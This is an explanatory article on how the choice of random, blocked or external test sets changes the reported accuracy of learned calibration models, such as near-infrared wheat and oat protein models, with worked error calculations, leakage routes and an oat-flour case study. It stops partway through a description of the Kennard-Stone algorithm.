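# Random, blocked and external test sets: how the split changes the reported accuracy of learned calibration models

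## What a calibration model is and how it is tested

A calibration model is a function, learned from data, that converts an instrument's signal into a quantity or a substance's identity. Grain inspectors use such models to estimate the protein content of wheat from the light that passes through it, and makers of wearable devices use them to estimate blood pressure from light passed through the skin. Developers test each model on samples whose true values they know, and publish the error. The error depends a good deal on which samples they pick. A second scan of a fruit already in the training data is an easier test than a fruit from the next year's harvest. "Calibration" has a different meaning for weather forecasts and classifiers, which are called calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

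### From light to protein

Laboratories have routinely measured wheat protein with near-infrared light since the 1970s, according to *Simplifying Wheat Quality Assessment*. The instrument sends light just beyond the visible red, at wavelengths of roughly 700 to 2,500 nanometres, onto or through the kernels and records how much the grain absorbs at each wavelength. The calibration model takes this row of numbers, called the spectrum, and returns a single number, the protein content in percent. In *Protein content prediction in single wheat kernels using hyperspectral imaging*, Caporaso, Whitworth and Fisk (2018) used a camera that records 256 wavelength bands.

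No textbook formula converts a grain sample's near-infrared spectrum into its protein content. The N–H bonds in protein absorb near-infrared light, but so do the C–H and O–H bonds in starch, oil and water, and *Updated Overview of Infrared Spectroscopy Methods for Detecting Mycotoxins on Cereals* describes the resulting bands as broad and overlapping. Particle size and temperature also alter the spectrum. Developers therefore derive the relationship from examples. They collect grain, record each sample's spectrum, measure its protein in the laboratory, and use an algorithm to search for the combination of wavelengths that best reproduces the laboratory figures.

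The laboratory figure is the reference value, the trusted measurement that the model is trained to reproduce. For US wheat and soybeans it comes from combustion, in which an analyser burns the sample and measures the nitrogen. The Federal Grain Inspection Service's *FGIS to Change Protein Reference Method* (1994) made this the official method. Reference values also contain errors, and *The Sample, the Spectra and the Maths* (Cozzolino, 2020) reports that developers often ignore them. These errors are part of any difference between the model's prediction and the laboratory value.

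The official US wheat calibration is based on more than 30,000 samples, according to the Agricultural Marketing Service, the agency that now runs the inspections. Some of the data were included to keep the grain's temperature from affecting the result. Inspectors scanned 712 samples at 22 °C, then cooled them to 0 °C or warmed them to 40 °C and scanned them again, which gave 1,424 spectra from only 712 samples.

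A replicate is a repeated measurement of the same physical sample. A batch is a set of samples measured or produced in one session, harvest or production run. "Related samples" is the wider term for samples that share something besides the quantity of interest, such as a fruit, person, site, day, batch or instrument.

### Partial least squares, random forests and neural networks

Most models for spectra use partial least squares (PLS). In *Infrared Spectrometry as a High-Throughput Phenotyping Technology to Predict Complex Traits*, Bresolin and Dórea (2020) found that 101 of 113 papers on cattle, milk and meat used it. The prediction is a weighted sum of the absorbances plus a constant. The weights are hard to find when there are far more of them than samples. With 30 samples and 1,060 wavelengths, for example, ordinary least squares can reproduce every training value exactly, including its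 noise.

PLS avoids this by first compressing the spectrum into a few factors. Each factor is a weighted sum of the readings at all the wavelengths, with weights that make it vary as strongly as possible together with the reference values. Later factors capture variation that the earlier ones missed. An ordinary regression on the factors then gives the prediction. The developer must decide how many factors to keep. A model with too few misses real variation in the samples, and one with too many fits peculiarities of the training set and predicts new samples badly. Caporaso and colleagues kept 12 in their best wheat model.

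A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random resample of the training data. A tree sorts each sample by a series of thresholds, such as whether its absorbance at 1,200 nanometres is above 0.4, until the sample reaches an end point. The tree then predicts the average reference value of the training samples that ended there. A neural network passes the signal through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a curved function to it. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the error on the training data. The official US wheat calibration is a neural network. Forests and networks can both model relations that a weighted sum of absorbances cannot, but they can also fit individual training samples very closely.

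*A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) distinguishes the weights, which the algorithm fits, from choices such as the number of factors, which the analyst makes by comparing variants of the model. Samples used in these comparisons can no longer provide an independent test of the chosen model.

### RMSE and R²

Two measures of error recur in this literature. Write yᵢ for the reference value of sample i, ŷᵢ for the prediction, ȳ for the mean of the reference values and n for the number of samples. The root mean square error is

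RMSE = √( Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / n )

and the coefficient of determination is

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Take five invented wheat samples:

| Sample | Reference protein (%) | Predicted protein (%) | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 10.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 13.0 | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 12.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 14.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |

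The squared errors add up to 2.0, so the RMSE is √(2.0/5), or 0.63 percentage points of protein. The squared differences between the reference values and their mean of 12 add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than predicting the mean for every sample.

R² depends on the spread of the samples as well as on the errors. If the five samples had run from 8 to 16 percent in steps of two, with the same errors, the RMSE would still be 0.63 but R² would rise to 0.95. *Performance of a Handheld MicroNIR Instrument for Determining Protein Levels*, a sorghum study, reports a PLS model with an R² of 0.95 on its 59 calibration samples and 0.87 on 33 others. Part of that drop arose because protein varied less among the 33 (a standard deviation of 2.11 against 2.70). With the wider spread, the same errors would have given an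 R² of about 0.92. RMSE is therefore a safer basis for comparing two tests of the same model.

RMSECV is the RMSE in cross-validation, and RMSEP is the RMSE on a separate test set. In the sorghum study, the model had seven factors, an RMSECV of 0.62 and an RMSEP of 0.76. A second model, with nine factors, had a slightly lower RMSECV (0.59) but a slightly higher RMSEP (0.82) on the 33 test samples. Too many factors would produce this pattern, but the developers had also preprocessed the spectra differently for the two models.

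### Four ways to choose the test samples

A model's error on its training samples is a poor guide to its error on new ones. In *Harnessing faba bean MAGIC populations for enhanced protein content*, a protein model had a standard error of 0.32 on the beans it was fitted to and 0.75 in cross-validation. Researchers agree that some data should be held back for testing, but they disagree about which data.

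Suppose a grain cooperative takes two samples from each of three deliveries, A, B and C, and scans every sample twice. It now has three batches, six samples and twelve scans. A year later it receives a fourth delivery, D, and scans one sample from it twice.

| Scan | Batch | Sample | Replicate | Random split | Fold in 4-fold cross-validation | Split blocked by batch | External test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
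| 1 | A | A1 | 1 | train | 3 | train | train |
| 2 | A | A1 | 2 | **test** | 1 | train | train |
| 3 | A | A2 | 1 | train | 2 | train | train |
| 4 | A | A2 | 2 | train | 4 | train | train |
| 5 | B | B1 | 1 | train | 4 | train | train |
| 6 | B | B1 | 2 | train | 2 | train | train |
| 7 | B | B2 | 1 | **test** | 1 | train | train |
| 8 | B | B2 | 2 | train | 3 | train | train |
| 9 | C | C1 | 1 | train | 2 | **test** | train |
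| 10 | C | C1 | 2 | **test** | 1 | **test** | train |
| 11 | C | C2 | 1 | train | 4 | **test** | train |
| 12 | C | C2 | 2 | train | 3 | **test** | train |
| 13 | D | D1 | 1 | – | – | – | **test** |
| 14 | D | D1 | 2 | – | – | – | **test** |

A random split draws the test scans at random from all measurements, regardless of how the scans are related. Many papers call a single split of this kind a hold-out. In this example, the test set contains scans 2, 7 and 10, and the training set contains another scan of the same sample for each of them. Scan 1, for instance, shows the same wheat as scan 2.

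In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the scans into k parts and trains the model k times, each time leaving out a different part and testing the model on it. When k equals the number of scans, this is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Rotating the test part does not keep replicate scans together, and in the table's four folds each scan's replicate is still in the training data when that scan is tested. Repeating the procedure with new random folds makes the reported accuracy more stable, but Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that a stable score can still estimate the wrong quantity.

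A blocked split keeps each group of related samples wholly in training or wholly in test. If the group is the batch, all four scans of delivery C go into the test set and the model is trained on A and B. Repeating this with each batch left out in turn is blocked cross-validation. The developer has to specify the group, because a split blocked by sample could put scans 9 and 10 in the test set while leaving scans 11 and 12, from the same delivery, in training. Blocking also shows how few independent cases there may be. Twelve scans from three deliveries provide only three for a claim about new deliveries. Similarly, in an example by Baygin and colleagues, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people provide only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people.

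An external test set is collected separately from the training data, for example in a later season, at another place or with another instrument. Delivery D is an external test set because the cooperative trains on all twelve scans from the first year and tests on the second year.

Some chemists choose test samples systematically, for instance with the Kennard-Stone algorithm, which selects samples from across the range of spectra. Whichever split developers use, they have to make it before any step that learns from the data. If they select the best wavelengths using all twelve scans and split afterwards, they cause what statisticians call leakage, where the model is built with information about the test samples that would not be available in use.

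A test's optimism is the amount by which it understates the error in the intended use. The error ratio, which is the RMSE under the blocked or external test divided by the RMSE under the random split, is a convenient measure of it. A ratio of 1 means that the choice of split made no difference. *The Use of Infrared Spectroscopy for the Quantification of Bioactive Compounds* cites a fruit study by Cunha Júnior and colleagues in which the cross-validation error (RMSECV) was 2.5 to 2.9 grams per kilogram and the prediction error (RMSEP) on fruit from the following season was 5.1 to 6.8, about twice as much.

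### The words "external validation"

Strictly, external validation means testing a model on another population. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) reserves the term for data from a different distribution, such as data collected at another time or hospital. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (2024) classifies random splits, cross-validation and leave-one-out as internal testing.

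Papers on spectra often use the term "external validation" for much less demanding tests. Caporaso and colleagues took 10 to 12 kernels from each of about 190 batches of wheat. They set aside a random fifth of the kernels and called it both an "independent" and an "external" validation set, though almost every kernel in it must have had others from its batch in the training set. Their RMSEP of 0.94 percentage points therefore estimates the error for new kernels from known batches. *Detection of Adulterants in Powdered Foods Using Near-Infrared Spectroscopy and Chemometrics* (Vera, Salvador-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) cites as examples of external validation a study that divided replicates between training and test sets and another that split one set of 315 samples into 171 and 144. In *Effective Identification of Low-Gliadin Wheat Lines by Near Infrared Spectroscopy (NIRS)*, however, the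 term refers to tests on wheat from the 2013 and 2014 harvests.

Reviewers who checked methods sections found the label "external validation" unreliable. Bresolin and Dórea counted 32 papers that reported an external validation, but only 17 had held out a whole farm, herd, year, batch or similar unit. Meneses Quelal, Pilamunga Hurtado and Burbano Pulles (2026), in *AI-Driven Food Fraud Detection Systems*, found some form of external validation in 15 of 83 records and judged seven of those independent.

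The term "validation set" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means the data used to choose a model's settings, but the entry for *evaluation data* in IUPAC's official chemistry vocabulary uses "validation data" to mean the data used to judge the finished model. According to the entry, such data should be independent of the training data, but it does not specify how independent. Davies, in a column for *Spectroscopy Europe*, proposed a stricter wording, that the set must consist of samples "which could not have influenced a calibration". He described a manuscript he had seen, with the product disguised as olive oil, that tried to tell four regions apart using one bottle from each. It used 45 spectra per bottle, 25 for training and the other 20 for testing. Such a test can show that the model recognises the four bottles, but not whether it can distinguish the regions.

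### Matching the split to the use

The split must imitate the model's stated use, because the test estimates the error for that use. This applies equally to models for grain, air sensors and blood pressure. Camacho makes it a general rule of validation, and Baygin and colleagues frame it as deciding first what will be new when the model is used.

| Intended use | What will be new | Split that imitates it |
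|---|---|---|
| More samples from batches already in the training data | the sample | random by sample, with replicates kept together |
| The next delivery, harvest or production run | the batch | whole batches held out |
| Another farm, field or city | the site | whole sites held out |
| Another patient or wearer | the person | all data from some people held out |
| Months of service without an update | the date | test data later than the training data by that interval |
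| Another copy of the instrument | the device | whole devices held out |

By this standard, a random split is sometimes correct. If the cooperative only wants to measure the rest of deliveries A, B and C, it should test on other samples from those deliveries, and holding out a whole delivery would probably make the model look worse than it will be. Camacho allows for errors in both directions but considers overestimating performance the more common risk. The reported error is misleading when someone measures it on known deliveries but sells the instrument for use on new ones. Davies recalls that instrument makers once tried wheat calibrations developed in the United States on European wheat and were disappointed with the results. To get independent samples, he advised waiting for "next year". The ASTM standard, *Standard Practice for Validation of Empirically Derived Multivariate Calibrations*,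 limits a validated calibration to the kind of samples represented in its validation set.

Splitting an existing data set cannot test a model under conditions that are missing from the data. If the cooperative scanned all its wheat on one instrument, it needs new measurements to find the model's error on a second instrument, whether it splits the existing scans randomly or in blocks.

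## Why related samples make the test error too small

Samples from the same batch often share an error. Suppose one delivery of wheat was unusually warm when the cooperative scanned it, so the model's predictions for all its samples are about half a percentage point too high. If some of these samples are in the training set, the model can learn to subtract the half point from the others. A random split therefore tests the model with a correction that it cannot make for new deliveries.

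### The size of the bias in a simple model

Suppose that a model has already learned everything that wheat batches have in common, and that the remaining error in each sample has two parts:

error = b + e

The batch offset b is the same for every sample in a batch and varies between batches, with mean zero and variance B. The noise e varies from sample to sample, with mean zero and variance N, and includes the error in the laboratory's reference value.

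For a sample from a new batch, the model has no information about b. Its best guess is zero, so the expected squared error is

N + B

Now let the training set contain m samples from the test sample's batch, and let the spectrum show which batch that is. The average error of these m samples equals the offset plus some averaged noise, which has variance N/m. The best linear estimate of b is this average multiplied by w = mB/(mB + N), which pulls it towards zero when there are few samples or much noise. The estimate misses the true offset by an expected squared error of

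(1 − w)²B + w²N/m = BN/(mB + N)

The test sample has its own noise as well, which brings the total to

N + BN/(mB + N)

For example, if B = 0.25 and N = 0.16, the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points of protein, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

| Training samples from the test sample's batch (m) | Expected squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
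| 0 (new batch) | 0.410 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.258 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.168 | 0.41 |

With 20 related samples in the training set, the test RMSE is 0.41, but users with new batches will see an RMSE of 0.64, which is 1.56 times as high. A single related sample produces more than half of this difference, so a split that removes most of a batch from the training set still underestimates the error.

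The derivation assumes that the offsets are independent of each other, that the samples in a batch share nothing except the offset, and that new batches come from the same population as the old ones. It also assumes that the model recognises every known batch and makes the best use of its offset. A real model may learn only part of the offset, and its random-split RMSE would then lie between 0.41 and 0.64. The last assumption is that the model treats an unfamiliar batch as an average one. If the model misidentifies it as a known batch and applies that batch's offset, the expected squared error rises to N + B + wB, which gives an RMSE of 0.81.

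If the spectrum contains no information about the batch, the model cannot correct each batch separately. The split then matters much less, except when there are few batches, because the model's constant includes their average offset. With k equally large training batches, and ignoring a small noise term, the expected squared error is N + B(1 − 1/k) for another sample from one of those batches and N + B(1 + 1/k) for a sample from a new batch. The corresponding RMSEs are 0.57 and 0.70 with three batches, and 0.63 and 0.65 with thirty.

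Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, derived a general expression for this bias in linear models. The covariance between predicted and true values is larger in the folds than in use, and random cross-validation understates the expected squared error by twice the difference. In the example with k batches, the covariance is B/k in the folds and zero for a new batch, which gives the gap of 2B/k. They stress that the bias also affects regression methods that don't estimate the offsets, because the offsets in the training data still influence the fitted coefficients. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended the covariance result to any learning model, including neural networks, and to common measures of classification error. Both papers propose estimating the shortfall and adding it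 to the random cross-validation score. This avoids blocking but requires good estimates of variances such as B and N.

The same mathematics also shows when a random split is right. Rabinowicz and Rosset prove that random cross-validation is unbiased if the samples measured in use are related to the training data in the same way as the test folds are, and they criticise other researchers for treating it as unsuitable whenever data are correlated. Yuval and Rosset describe an intermediate case, in which a model will be used to measure a known entity on a new day. The model can legitimately use training data from that entity, but those data do not include the new day's offset. Random cross-validation wrongly estimates the error as if they did.

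### Whether a model can recognise the batch

Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, measured how strongly EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, identifies the person it came from. They calculated the signal's strength in several frequency bands. Among 15 people recorded four times over 199 days, differences between people made up 70.2% of the variance in these values and differences between sessions only 2.4%. In a second data set of 103 people, the shares were 80.7% and 2.9%.

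They then trained a model to distinguish 33 patients with depression from 30 healthy people. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, was 0.9996 when they split two-second segments at random and 0.939 when they tested it on people left out of training. They also trained a model only to recognise the people, and it reached an AUC of 1.000 when they looked up the diagnosis of each person it recognised. Recognition alone could have produced the near-perfect score. The 0.939 for new people suggests that the signal also contains some information about depression.

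The random split's results also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 over ten repeats compared with 0.045 when testing on new people, but this precision is misleading because the samples are related. Baygin and colleagues approximate the equivalent number of independent samples as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of samples, m the number per batch and ρ the correlation within a batch. In the wheat example, ρ is B/(B + N), or 0.61, so 600 samples in batches of 20 are equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

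A model that recognises people during one mental task may not recognise them during another. Ugail and colleagues trained a model on one task using recordings from a five-channel consumer headset, and it did no better than chance on a different task. They regard this result as provisional because some participants' identifiers were corrupted in the published data.

### Routes of leakage

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected 20 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage, affecting 329 papers in total. They divide leakage into eight types, from having no test set to testing on an unrepresentative sample. Seven routes to leakage matter most for calibration models, and some of them don't involve related samples.

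**Shared replicates.** Suppose a developer takes k spectra of each sample and assigns each spectrum to training with probability p. A test spectrum has k − 1 replicates, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is (1 − p)^(k − 1). The chance that at least one is there is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^(k − 1)

With a random 80% of the spectra in training, the chance that a test spectrum has another spectrum of the same sample in training is 80% for two spectra per sample and 99.2% for four. With 50 it is practically certain. *Overestimation of the classification model for Raman spectroscopy data of biological samples* (Bratchenko and Bratchenko, 2025) raised this problem with a model that detects bacterial vaginosis from the light a sample scatters. Its developers had taken 50 spectra of each sample and reported an accuracy of 99%. Wen, Tang and Wang (2025) agreed in *Reply to Bratchenko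 and Bratchenko* that their five-fold cross-validation could have put spectra of one sample in both the training and test sets and that the reported accuracy was too high. On 40 new samples, the model had been right for 90.75% of positive and 87.25% of negative cases. The replicates may not explain the whole drop, because the new samples could also have been harder to classify.

Test samples may share a batch, site or person with training samples. *Colon Tumor Discrimination Combining Independent Endoscopic Probe-Based Raman Spectroscopy* describes three ways to split optical measurements of colon tissue: by measurement, by biopsy or by patient. Splitting by biopsy can put tissue from the same patient in both the training and test sets. A model can then score well by recognising patients, for instance if some of them supplied only healthy tissue. The paper recommends splitting at the highest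 level, which here is the patient. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence.

Samples taken close together in time or space are often correlated. An air sensor that reads too high at noon will probably still read too high at 12:05, so a random split tests the model on readings that share their errors with nearby training readings. Overlapping windows cut from one recording are an extreme case because they contain many of the same readings. Camacho advises testing on a separate interval, far enough from the training data for the correlation to fade. For spatial data, Rabinowicz and Rosset consider random cross-validation suitable for filling the gaps in a climate map, but not for predicting next year's map from this year's stations.

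Suppose the cooperative scans all its high-protein wheat on Monday and all its low-protein wheat on Tuesday, when the lamp is slightly brighter. A model can then estimate protein from the lamp's brightness. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) warns of the same problem in laboratory data whose outcomes are unevenly distributed across batches. It also affects the wind-tunnel recordings of gases discussed below. Blocking cannot fully repair such a data set. If the cooperative holds out Tuesday, the model's error will be large partly because it has no low-protein wheat to learn from. The cooperative would have to scan new samples, with high- and low-protein wheat mixed on each day.

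Preprocessing fitted on all the data can also make the test error too small. Camacho generated 1,000 random variables for 20 samples, along with unrelated random reference values. When he selected the best variables using all 20 samples and then cross-validated a PLS model, it appeared to predict fairly well. This apparent predictive ability disappeared when he repeated the selection within each training set. A blocked split would not have helped, because the samples were unrelated. Averages and scaling factors calculated from all the samples can also leak information, though usually less. A correction that uses only a spectrum's own readings, such as a derivative, is safe because the developer can apply it the same way to any future spectrum.

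When samples from the same batch fall in both the training and validation folds, a developer who chooses the number of PLS factors by random cross-validation tends to keep factors that help identify the batch, because they lower the RMSECV. Those factors are useless or harmful on new batches. Testing the finished model on new batches gives a correct estimate of its error, but the developer may have already rejected a better model. The ranking of models can change a lot on new samples. In Bratchenko and Bratchenko's comparison of seven algorithms, the decision tree had the lowest accuracy in development but the third highest on new samples, while the random forest fell from third place (96.71%) to sixth (52.10%). Baygin and colleagues therefore advise keeping groups together in the tuning splits too.

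A developer who tries many models on the same test set and publishes the best result is selecting partly for luck. This happens even if the test samples come from another year and no model trains on them.

### Leakage and real change

In the simple model, the RMSE rises from 0.41 to 0.64 even though the new batches come from the same population as the old ones. It rises because the random test error did not include the batch offsets. Now suppose that next year's harvest also shifts all the predictions by 0.3 percentage points, perhaps because farmers have planted a new variety. The expected squared error becomes N + B + 0.3², or 0.50, and the RMSE becomes 0.71. A test on held-out batches from the first year would have given 0.64, which is correct for that year's wheat.

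Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish leakage from a model's failure to carry over to a different population, but their distinction depends on what the developer claims. If a developer tests a model in one region and claims that it works in others, Kapoor and Narayanan call this leakage, even when no information about the test samples has reached the model. Under the narrower definition used here, this is a test on the wrong samples rather than leakage. Both leakage and a real difference between populations can make the published error too low. A better split removes leakage, but a real difference calls for new measurements and perhaps a new calibration.

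### What the gap between random and blocked scores contains

Leakage may account for only part of the difference between a random and a blocked score. Real change between blocks may also contribute, for example if the blocks are years. The held-out batches may also be harder to predict than the average sample.

Blocking also reduces the amount of training data. Suppose the cooperative has three deliveries whose spectra carry no information about the batch. If it trains on two and tests on the third, the expected RMSE is 0.73. The final model, trained on all three, would have an RMSE of 0.70 on a new delivery. The blocked test therefore slightly overestimates the error, but its result is much closer than the RMSE of 0.57 for known deliveries.

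*WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for testing models under changed conditions, includes a comparison that controls for two of these factors. A model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields had an accuracy of 49.6% on North American ones. Comparing this with its score on European images would have been misleading, because wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to detect. The researchers instead replaced some of the European training images with North American ones, and accuracy on North American images rose to 63.3%. Both tests used North American images and the training sets were about the same size, so neither harder photographs nor a loss of data explains the 13.7-point difference. It can still reflect both real change between the continents and ordinary differences between fields.

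A developer with enough data can separate the causes further:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training with and without samples from the test batch | test samples, size of the training set | the benefit of related samples |
| Training on many and on few batches, all of them unrelated to the test batch | test samples | the loss of training data |
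| Testing on new batches from the old season and from the new one | the model | real change, plus any difference in difficulty |
| Training on the old season and on other batches from the new one | test samples from the new season, size of the training set | real change alone |

For the comparison in the first row, suppose the cooperative has 30 deliveries of 20 samples each. It sets aside ten samples from one delivery for testing and trains two models on 580 samples each. One model gets all the samples from the other 29 deliveries. The other gets 570 of those and the remaining ten from the test delivery. Repeating this for every delivery and averaging the results reduces the effect of any unusual delivery.

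Medical researchers also disagree about the role of lost training data. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that holding out whole people is not always a valid substitute for a random split. Standard theory assumes that the split is independent of the data, but a split by person is not. Others have argued that when people differ greatly, a model trained without some of them may under-fit, missing part of the pattern it needs.

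In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) measured how much a model relies on recognising people, without removing any training data. They used smartphone voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without. They shuffled the diagnoses among the people, keeping the same diagnosis for all of a person's recordings, and split the recordings at random. A model cannot learn the disease from shuffled diagnoses, so an AUC above 0.5 must come from recognising the speakers. The shuffled AUCs centred on 0.95, and the AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of them, which suggests that the model had learned little or nothing about the disease. In a tapping test, also with 22 people, the true diagnoses gave a clearly better score than the shuffled ones. Recognition contributed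 less as the number of people grew. The researchers found signs of under-fitting when they held out whole people, but concluded that this could not by itself explain the gap between that split and the random one. They recommend adding more people to the training data to reduce under-fitting.

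## Oat flour: one data set split seven ways

Westad and Marini (2015), in *Validation of chemometric models*, tested PLS models for oat flour in seven ways on the same 166 samples. The samples were harvested from 2006 to 2008 and came from 12 varieties of naked oats, which lose their hulls in threshing. Each sample had two near-infrared spectra, 332 in all. The tutorial does not name what the models predict. It was presumably protein or beta-glucan, a soluble fibre, since the original study, *Use of Near Infrared Reflectance and Transmittance Coupled to Robust Calibration* (Bellato, Del Frate and colleagues, 2011), measured these two. With no unit given, readers can judge little from the errors about whether the models were good enough to use, but they can still compare the splits.

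In the table, RMSEC is the error on the samples used to fit the model. The last column gives the situation each test simulates.

| Split | Training / test data | Factors | RMSEC | RMSECV | RMSEP | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test set | 210 / 122 spectra | 8 | 0.37 | – | 0.44 | often a second scan of a known sample |
| Random 20-fold cross-validation | 332 spectra | 10 | 0.35 | 0.41 | – | nearly always a second scan of a known sample |
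| One scan of each sample against the other | 332 spectra | 8 | 0.35 | 0.37 | – | always a second scan of a known sample |
| Whole samples left out | 166 samples | 8 | 0.37 | 0.44 | – | a new sample of a known variety and harvest |
| Three varieties held out | 118 / 47 samples | 7 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.58 | a new variety |
| 2008 held out, factors chosen by random cross-validation | 113 / 53 samples | 7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.78 | the next harvest |
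| 2008 held out, factors chosen by cross-validation across years | 113 / 53 samples | 5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 | the next harvest |

These figures come from the tutorial's table, and some differ from those in its text. For the last row, the text swaps the two errors, giving an RMSECV of 0.60 and an RMSEP of 0.63. For the held-out varieties, the text gives an RMSECV of 0.54 and a leave-one-out cross-validation result of 0.44, so the table probably contains the leave-one-out figure by mistake. The other differences are trivial.

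### New scans, new samples and new varieties

About 63% of the test spectra in the random split have a replicate in the training set, by the formula given earlier, since 210 of the 332 spectra are used for training. The share is about 95% in random 20-fold cross-validation, and it was 100% when Westad and Marini trained on one scan of every sample and tested on the other. They describe this last split as a test of how precisely one can re-measure the same sample. Its RMSECV was 0.37, barely higher than the RMSEC of 0.35.

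Leaving out whole samples gave an RMSECV of 0.44, compared with 0.41 for random cross-validation, a ratio of 1.07. Shared replicates therefore seem to have made little difference to the reported error here. Westad and Marini describe the error for new samples as much higher, but their random test set also gave 0.44. Elsewhere in the tutorial they criticise researchers for treating an error of 0.45 as lower than one of 0.49, which is a slightly larger difference. The two cross-validation errors aren't fully comparable, because Westad and Marini averaged the two scans of each sample before leaving whole samples out, and averaging reduces noise.

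New varieties were clearly harder to predict. Westad and Marini fitted a model to nine varieties and tested it on the other three, which gave an RMSEP of 0.58. Cross-validation on the nine had given an error of 0.44 with leave-one-out and 0.54 when whole varieties were left out. One of the three new varieties had spectra outside the range of the training data, and Westad and Marini think this may explain the difference between 0.54 and 0.58. Most varieties had samples from all three years, so this test did not include a new harvest.

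### The 2008 harvest

For the year test, Westad and Marini set aside the 53 samples from 2008 and built two models on the 113 samples from 2006 and 2007. They chose the number of factors for one model by random ten-fold cross-validation, which gave seven factors and an RMSECV of 0.40. That model's RMSEP on the 2008 samples was 0.78, or 1.95 times the RMSECV.

For the other model they used two-fold cross-validation by year, training on 2006 and testing on 2007, then the reverse. This led to a model with five factors. The RMSECV and the RMSEP on the 2008 samples were 0.60 and 0.63, though versions of the figures differ on which is which. A developer with only the first two harvests could therefore have predicted the error on the third fairly well, and would also have had a better model.

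This close agreement may be partly luck. Each model in the two-fold procedure was trained on a single harvest, while the final model was trained on two, so the cross-validation error should have been somewhat too high. But 2008 may have differed more from the earlier years than they did from each other, which would have made the cross-validation error too low. The two effects could have cancelled out.

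There is good evidence that 2008 was unusual. Westad and Marini calculated Hotelling's T² for each new sample, which measures how far its factor values are from the centre of the training data:

T² = Σ tₐ² / sₐ²

Here tₐ is the sample's value on factor a, measured from the training mean, and sₐ² is the variance of that factor in the training data. All but one of the 2008 samples exceeded the critical limit, so the models were extrapolating. The error ratio of 1.95 therefore includes both real change between harvests and the optimism that comes from related samples, and the tutorial's figures are not enough to separate the two effects. The figures also come from a single test year, and another year could have given a noticeably different result. Even if the errors of the 53 samples were independent and normally distributed, the RMSEP would have a standard error of about 10%, and the errors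 may not be independent because the samples share a harvest.

### Why the split changed the model

Both models learned from the same 113 samples, and the only difference the tutorial describes is the number of factors. The two extra factors raised the error on the 2008 harvest from about 0.6 to 0.78. A random test set drawn from the first two harvests would probably not have shown this, because the extra factors improved the predictions for those harvests.

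To see how, let r be the error left in a sample after five factors (the reference value minus the prediction) and c the correction that the two extra factors add to the prediction. The mean squared error changes by

mean(c²) − 2 · mean(rc)

The extra factors help only if the corrections follow the remaining errors closely enough for the second term to outweigh the first. Suppose one of them picks up a difference in moisture between the 2006 and 2007 oats. Random cross-validation favours this factor because the training folds contain oats from both harvests. A model trained only on the 2006 oats cannot learn this difference. The factor may instead fit some peculiarity of 2006 and make the predictions for 2007 worse, in which case the developer drops it.

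The published errors indicate roughly how large these corrections were. On the training samples, the extra factors reduced the mean squared error from 0.46² to 0.35². In a least-squares fit this reduction equals mean(c²), so a typical correction was about 0.3. On the 2008 samples, the same factors raised the mean squared error by 0.21 to 0.25. If the corrections were unrelated to the errors in that harvest, mean(rc) would be zero and a typical correction would be 0.46 to 0.50. Corrections of this size are plausible because PLS corrections are proportional to the factor values, which were extreme in the 2008 samples.

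The split also affected which wavelengths appeared to matter. Westad and Marini compared each wavelength's weight in the full model with its weight in the models that left out one fold, and tested whether the weight differed reliably from zero. When the folds separated only the two scans of each sample, the weights hardly changed and large parts of the spectrum appeared significant. When the folds were years, the weights varied more and less of the spectrum appeared significant.

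The training set had enough samples, but they came from only two harvests. Westad and Flåten (2024), in *A retrospective view on non-linear methods in chemometrics, and future directions*, give a rule of thumb of six training samples per factor, by which the 113 samples would support 18 factors. They also consider conservative validation even more important for non-linear methods such as support vector machines and neural networks, which have more settings to choose.

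Chemists disagree about whether cross-validation counts as validation. Esbensen and Geladi (2010), in *Principles of Proper Validation*, accept only a separate test set. Westad and Marini also consider a representative, independent test set the most conservative check, but they argue that developers still need cross-validation across the right groups to choose the model. The oat results support their argument. Testing on the 2008 samples showed that the seven-factor model was poor, but a developer who then used those samples to choose five factors would need another harvest for an independent test.

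### Kennard-Stone and duplex

The Kennard-Stone algorithm, mentioned earlier as an alternative to random selection, works as follows:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of spectra.
2. Put the two most distant samples in the training set.
3. For each remaining sample, find the distance to its nearest training sample, and move the sample with the largest such distance into the training set.
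4. Repeat step 3 until the training set is large enough. The leftover samples form the test set.

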